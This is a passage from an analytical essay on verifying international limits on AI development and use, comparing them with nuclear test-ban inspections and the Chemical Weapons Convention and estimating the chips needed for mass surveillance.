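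Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction between producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, which takes a few large plants, and turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. Command posts are like those bases in that there may be hundreds of them, and an army can also move them. A laptop that ranks targets looks the same as one that schedules fuel deliveries, and an inspector could tell them apart only by reading files that might name informants or next week's targets. A data centre's operator can give inspectors codes in place of records, but at a command post the file that would show compliance is often itself secret.

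Inspectors might be easier to accept if their own country has less to gain from the secrets they see. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia help develop verification, since it has no frontier AI models that a rival's secrets could improve. The paper admits that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments that accept inspections still have to agree on how many are enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

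Suppose there were 70 such tremors a year (an invented figure) and inspectors picked among them at random, although real inspectors would have started with the most suspicious ones. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it and seven would have a 10% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 37% and 68%. Seismology alone can't determine how many inspections are enough, because that depends on how many secret tests a government could tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore calls both three and seven political judgements. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

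Daley argues that better monitoring could make this kind of disagreement worse for AI. Software that can spot an undeclared training run in power and chip records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A state that fears this will hand over less data. The other side then becomes less certain, its sceptics demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

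The sensor at Votkinsk suggests that this cycle isn't inevitable. It helped because it revealed less than earlier proposals would have, whereas Daley worries about tools that reveal more. Daley similarly proposes that monitoring systems separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, in a way that the inspected state can check for itself. Daley calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it would work for AI computing against a hostile state. Separating the information should be easier for a count of chips than for a log of requests, so the cycle probably threatens deployment limits and use bans more than it threatens a ceiling on training.

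### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest thing to a verified ban on a purpose. It bans every toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Inspectors can't see intentions, so they mostly check materials and sites. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, with the strictest rules for nerve agents such as sarin. Inspectors also visit chemical plants that make none of the listed substances. In 2024 and 2025 they planned 200 industrial inspections a year, 130 of them at such plants.

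The convention's verification annex, published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections), also covers what happens when a violation is suspected. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the organisation's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. Such inspections are much harder to start under MIRI's draft treaty, because that treaty's own council must approve each one by consensus.

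Yet it appears that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Instead, they launched air strikes a week later. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to use such inspections when a great power backs the suspect, as Russia backed Syria. A right to inspect may be worth little if using it means a dispute with Russia or, under an AI treaty, with the United States or China.

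Investigations of alleged use have achieved more. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts that in April 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017, three years after its declared stockpile was destroyed. The government had either hidden some sarin or made more. Investigators can establish that sarin was used because it leaves traces in soil and victims' blood. But even the OPCW needed insiders. In August 2025, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, experts from its weapons programme told the organisation about items missing from Syria's declaration of 12 years earlier, according to OPCW (2026).

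AI has no obvious equivalent of the chemicals. Chips are the easiest candidate to count, but they are more like the vessels in a chemical plant, which can make almost anything. A model's weights are closer to a chemical, because inspectors can identify them by a fingerprint and negotiators could list dangerous models in schedules. But anyone with access to the weights can copy them, so destroying one copy doesn't show that no others remain.

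For surveillance and targeting, a general-purpose model is more like chlorine than sarin. Waterworks need chlorine, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules don't list it, but it becomes a banned weapon when used to poison people. Lavender would be closer to sarin, since a program that rates how likely people are to be militants has few peaceful uses. However, a small team can write such a program without buying anything unusual.

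The data may be the closest equivalent of an ingredient. An agency can't rank a whole population without first collecting its calls, movements or purchases, and a collection that large takes up storage and involves many people. Inspectors might learn something by checking for such archives, although telephone companies and tax offices have lawful ones. Even then, inspectors would have no equivalent of the blood tests that provided the most useful evidence in Syria, because no such test can show that a model chose somebody.

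### Do limits on development miss the uses that matter?

Critics of development limits can object that inspectors would verify what is easiest to measure, while small or existing models are already good enough for surveillance and targeting. The cases largely support this objection. A laptop could run a program like Lavender, much of Xinjiang's platform seemed to rely on simple rules, and a phone chip might be able to guide a basic autonomous drone. MIRI's draft would also let people keep running existing models that exceed its ceiling. The ceiling probably wouldn't have prevented any of the use cases in the table, except perhaps the American military's use of Claude, and only if it had taken effect before Anthropic trained the model.

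One reply is that MIRI is worried about a different danger, superintelligence. A ceiling meant to prevent that hasn't failed if an army still uses ordinary software to choose targets, though diplomats shouldn't present it as a solution to both problems. Harack and colleagues add that agreements on the sources of power, such as coal and steel, tend to be more robust than agreements on the tanks made from them. Chips are a comparable source of power for AI, because most powerful misuses will need them, although nobody can list every misuse in advance.

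Limits on chips could also restrict the most extensive surveillance. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters reads transcripts of two-minute phone calls, each about 400 tokens long. Reading Unit 8200's million calls an hour would take about 56 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Reading five billion calls a day, as a very large country might want to, would take about 11,600. Foreign intelligence would probably notice a site that big, but it would look like any other data centre. If a model one-twentieth the size were good enough, 580 chips would do. So the objection seems right about targeting and most surveillance, but only partly right about surveillance of a billion people.

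### Would states keep a ban that nobody can check?

The corresponding objection to use bans is that only honest states would obey them, and nobody could tell which states those were. Yet states do keep some unverified bans, such as the one on blinding lasers. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this ban even depends on what a laser's designers intended rather than on its power. They think states mostly comply with such rules for fear that an enemy will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that this reciprocity was key to compliance.

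Reciprocity works only if the other side knows about the violation. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides' restraint about bombing cities collapsed. Everybody could see what had happened. An army that starts letting software choose its targets drops the same bombs as before, so its enemy may not notice the change and respond to it. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, but many armies expect AI to be very valuable.

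Vaynman and Volpe may have a better reply. They suggest that, for technologies like AI, states might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, because they can observe the effects of an action without inspecting secret systems. However, they can then respond only after the damage is done. The UN human rights office effectively took this approach in Xinjiang when it judged the detentions rather than the software. Negotiators could similarly forbid detention without individual evidence, whatever tools the police use. Such a rule would no longer really be about AI, but outsiders would have a much better chance of checking compliance.

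### Designs that combine the rules

Since each kind of rule misses something, several designs combine them. Harack and colleagues describe linking training to deployment by having monitored chips run only models whose fingerprints match those of models that passed the training checks. The system in Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would go further and record evidence that identifies every job a data centre runs. In principle, inspectors could then use one system to check a training ceiling, a list of approved models and some use bans. But this evidence would reveal much more than Votkinsk's narrow sensor did, which would give a state good reason for the fears that Daley describes.

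Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and propose a new organisation with its own inspectors. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and visit sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful neighbour. This could solve the problem that left the chemical convention's challenge inspections unused, but only for activities that use enough computing to trigger an inspection. The ranking of 100,000 residents would use too little.

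The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), also at Uppsala University, finds in the record of arms control that oversight often increases with the danger of a weapon. It thinks AI rules could most feasibly follow this pattern by adding more compliance mechanisms instead of more intrusive ones. Adding mechanisms helps most when cheats can't evade several with the same trick. If three checks each had an independent 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have a 66% chance. But if the checks are the chip register, the data-centre records and a whistleblower programme, an officer who uses a downloaded model on an unregistered machine avoids the first two, and the chance falls to 30%.

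A design closer to the chemical convention would add investigations of alleged use. States would register chips, keep sealed records at declared data centres and require the police to make a sealed record of the reasons for each arrest when it happens. If thousands of arrests followed, investigators could interview detainees in private and compare what they learned with the recorded reasons. Police who had secretly used a ranking would have to invent a separate explanation for every person on it. They might manage this for 50 people, but 15,000 would be difficult, and some of the officials who wrote the explanations might reveal what they had done.
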